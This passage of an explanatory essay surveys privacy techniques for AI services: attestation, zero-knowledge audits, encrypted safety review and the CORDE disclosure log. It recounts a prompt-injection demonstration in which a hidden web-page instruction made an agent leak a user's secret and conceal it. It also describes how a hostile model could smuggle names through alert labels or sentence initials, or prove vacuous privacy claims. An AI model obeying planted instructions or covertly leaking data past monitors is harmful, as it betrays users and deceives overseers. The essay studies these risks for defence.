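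Someone still has to decide what each task needs. A fixed rule for taxi bookings is easy to write and check. If a language model decides for each request, the patient is relying on a model's judgment again.

### What it means to verify the program

Remote attestation needs special hardware, while a zero-knowledge proof uses mathematics to let a prover convince a verifier that a statement is true. *Optimizing Privacy-Preserving Primitives to Support LLM-Scale Applications* (Jandali, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lists three properties that such a proof must have: an honest prover can convince the verifier of a true statement, a dishonest prover can't convince the verifier of a false one, and the verifier learns only that the statement is true. An AI company could publish a fingerprint of its model's weights, then prove that a particular answer came from those weights without revealing them.

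Proving every answer this way is still impractical for large models. *IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu et al., 2026) reduces the overhead by having an auditor pose as an ordinary customer and demand proofs for a small random sample of requests. Suppose a company uses a cheaper model for 10% of its requests, and a check on one of those requests detects the substitution only 1% of the time. After about 3,000 checks, the auditor has a 95% chance of catching the company. For a service that handles billions of requests, the added overhead is around 1% or less.

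Auditing a company with random requests works if the company cheats to save money, because it would have to cheat often to gain much. But a company that wants to read one patient's letter needs to cheat only once, and the auditor's requests would almost certainly miss that.

Neither technique shows that a program protects privacy. If a program sends every letter to an advertiser, remote attestation will correctly confirm that this program is running. As Shiina and colleagues point out, protected hardware doesn't by itself restrict what a program sends over a network or writes to a disk, so someone has to check what the program does. A zero-knowledge proof of the kind Guo and colleagues propose keeps the model secret, but the company still sees the customer's request, including the patient's letter.

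A well-designed service can also have a flaw outside the part that users verify. The LessWrong post *private ai clouds are the future of inference* describes a security review by the firm Trail of Bits of Meta's Private Processing, which runs AI tools in protected hardware. The firm found that a malicious server could give each user a different encryption key, which could let it identify who sent a request.

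The protected area also has to cover all of the model's work, but large models run much faster on graphics chips, which often sit outside it. When Batan Arachchige and colleagues passed calculations to such a chip without disguising them, an attacker could reconstruct users' prompts with about 80% accuracy from the numbers the chip received. They solved this by adding noise to the numbers before sending them and removing its effect from the results inside the protected area.

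Fully homomorphic encryption would remove the need to trust the machine. The hospital would encrypt its letters, the company's model would process them without decrypting them, and only the hospital could read the result. This takes a very large amount of computation at the scale of a language model, according to Jandali and colleagues. The encryption would protect the letters only from the company. Once the hospital decrypted and published a rewritten letter, readers could still identify the patient from it.

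### When something has to be disclosed

Differential privacy works by hiding individuals, so it can't help a company that needs to know which customer is misusing its model. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* previewed Private Safety Processing, a system for this problem. OpenAI promises certain business customers that it will not retain their prompts or the model's replies. But some misuse is visible only across many conversations, so detecting it requires analyzing them together.

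Under the new system, the conversations stay on the customer's own infrastructure, or OpenAI stores them encrypted with keys that only the customer controls. Automated software reviews them. If it detects a risk, the customer receives a full alert, while OpenAI sees only the category and severity. The customer can choose to share more to appeal. The one exception is images that the system flags as possible child sexual abuse, which OpenAI keeps for people to review because the law requires it to report such material.

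This is close to the system with eight labels, but without the noise. Each alert is small, but a series of them could carry a lot of information. Eight categories and four levels of severity, for example, would allow 32 different alerts. That is enough to represent every letter of the alphabet, so a hostile reviewing model could spell out a twelve-letter name in twelve alerts. Shiina and colleagues cite OpenAI's September white paper and say that the total disclosure over repeated reviews remains an open issue.

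Tetali argues in *Improving Safety with Privacy* that encryption and remote attestation can give stronger guarantees than a company's policy alone. Tetali, who leads the OpenAI team that builds this kind of infrastructure, lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the practical challenges. Updates are difficult because every new version has a new fingerprint, and inspecting the old version doesn't show that the new one is safe.

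Shiina and colleagues built CORDE, a system that keeps a user's data inside protected hardware by default. Before anything derived from that data can leave, CORDE must record exactly what it is sending, to whom and why, in a log that the user can read. It doesn't try to determine which disclosures are acceptable.

In one demonstration, a user told an AI agent a secret and asked it not to share it, then asked for a café's opening hours. The café's web page contained a hidden instruction to send the secret to another address and not mention this. The agent obeyed, and its reply gave only the opening hours. But the user could discover the leak from the log, which contained the full address the agent had contacted, with the secret in it.

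The log is useful only if the company can't tamper with it. A separate program in protected hardware keeps the log and numbers each user's records. When users ask for their records, they also get a signed statement of the latest number, so they can tell if any are missing. A dishonest company might keep two logs and show users the clean one. To prevent this, each log has its own cryptographic key, and users check that the agent they are talking to writes to the same log they will later read.

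Shiina and colleagues tested CORDE on 723 tasks that required frequent calls to simulated outside services. Recording every disclosure lengthened the average task by 0.44%. All 13,402 requests that reached the services matched a record in the log.

CORDE could make the hospital's record of its model's searches much harder to falsify. If the model searched for the rowing coach, the query would be in the log before it reached the search engine. But CORDE doesn't stop the query, and someone has to read the log to notice it. A reader might also miss a message that a hostile model had hidden in ordinary words. The log also wouldn't show whether the model had recognised the coach from its weights without sending anything.

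### Machine-checked privacy code

With all these designs, the hospital has to trust a much smaller amount of ordinary code instead of a language model. That code can still contain errors, even if the mathematics behind it is correct.

In 2012 Ilya Mironov showed how this could happen with Laplace noise. The proof of differential privacy assumes that the noise can take any value, but a computer can store only some numbers, and they are unevenly spaced. As a result, the usual way of generating the noise leaves gaps. Suppose, to simplify, that a program can produce only multiples of 0.3. If the true count is 40, it might publish 40.3, but it could not if the count were 41, because that would require noise of −0.7. Anyone who sees 40.3 can rule out 41, so no finite ε applies. Mironov found the weakness in all four general-purpose systems for differential privacy that were publicly available at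 the time.

One remedy is to add whole-number noise to whole-number counts, as Urania's software does. The programmer still has to generate that noise with exactly the right probabilities, and tests would probably not reveal a small error. A machine-checked proof can rule such errors out. The programmer writes the proof in a formal language, and a program called a proof checker confirms that every step follows from the rules of logic. SampCert, a library written in the language Lean, contains programs that generate Laplace and Gaussian noise, along with proofs that the programs produce the intended probabilities and that adding the noise gives differential privacy.

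The hospital could rely on code and a proof written by an untrusted language model if the checker accepted the proof. The checker applies the same rules whoever the author is, and its core can be small enough for experts to inspect closely. The hospital is in a much weaker position with a rewritten letter, because confirming that the text is safe may be as hard as writing it.

People still have to read the statement that the proof establishes. A hostile model could prove that its code is differentially private with δ = 1, which is true of every program, including one that publishes all the letters. It could also define two datasets as neighbours if they differ in one letter, when the hospital wants to protect all of a patient's letters together. These statements are usually short, so checking them is far easier than checking the proof. The proof also covers only what it models, which may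 not include the computer's source of random numbers or the time the program takes to run.

Shiina and colleagues' tool is a more modest automatic check. It examines a program before it runs and rejects it if private data could leave without a record. They applied it to six sections of an agent's code, 184 lines in total, and to the library code those sections used. The tool checked more than 41,000 low-level instructions in less than eight minutes, and all six sections passed. It relies on some components that it does not verify, including the software that runs the language model, and Shiina and colleagues say that their tests are not a formal proof of security. But like a proof checker, the tool applies the same rules regardless of who wrote the code.

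### Tasks that need free text

None of these methods gives a comparable guarantee for the hospital's original task of producing whole letters that researchers can read. One of eight labels carries 3 bits of information, while a letter of 500 tokens, from a vocabulary of 50,000, could carry up to about 7,800. That is more than enough for a hostile model to spell out the coach's name in the first letters of successive sentences, where neither a clerk nor another model would be likely to look.

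Code can still enforce a few narrow rules on a letter. The hospital knows each patient's name, address and record number, so a simple program can delete exact copies of them from whatever the model writes. The hospital could also let the model mark passages for deletion but not write new text, which would prevent it from inventing facts and make it harder to hide a message. Neither rule would remove the junior rowing team and the broken lift if the model leaves them in.

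Some free text needs less protection because of who will read it. When a model summarises a patient's history for that patient's own doctor, the doctor is entitled to know who the patient is, so the hospital mainly has to make sure the summary goes nowhere else. Information-flow rules can do that. The same is true of a reply to a patient's message. Investigating a rare failure is harder. Shiina and colleagues note that it may require the details of individual conversations, which totals can't supply, and the investigators may not be entitled to see them.

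Researchers could sometimes ask questions instead of reading letters. For each question, a model would label every patient, and code would publish the count with random noise added. This suits common conditions, but every new question uses up part of the privacy budget, and the noise makes counts for small groups unreliable. Suppose the hospital has 12 patients with the coach's blood disorder, and a researcher asks how many of them noticed bruises before their diagnosis. At ε = 1, if the published answer is 8, the true count could easily be anywhere from 5 to 11. To learn more than that, the researcher would have to read the letters.
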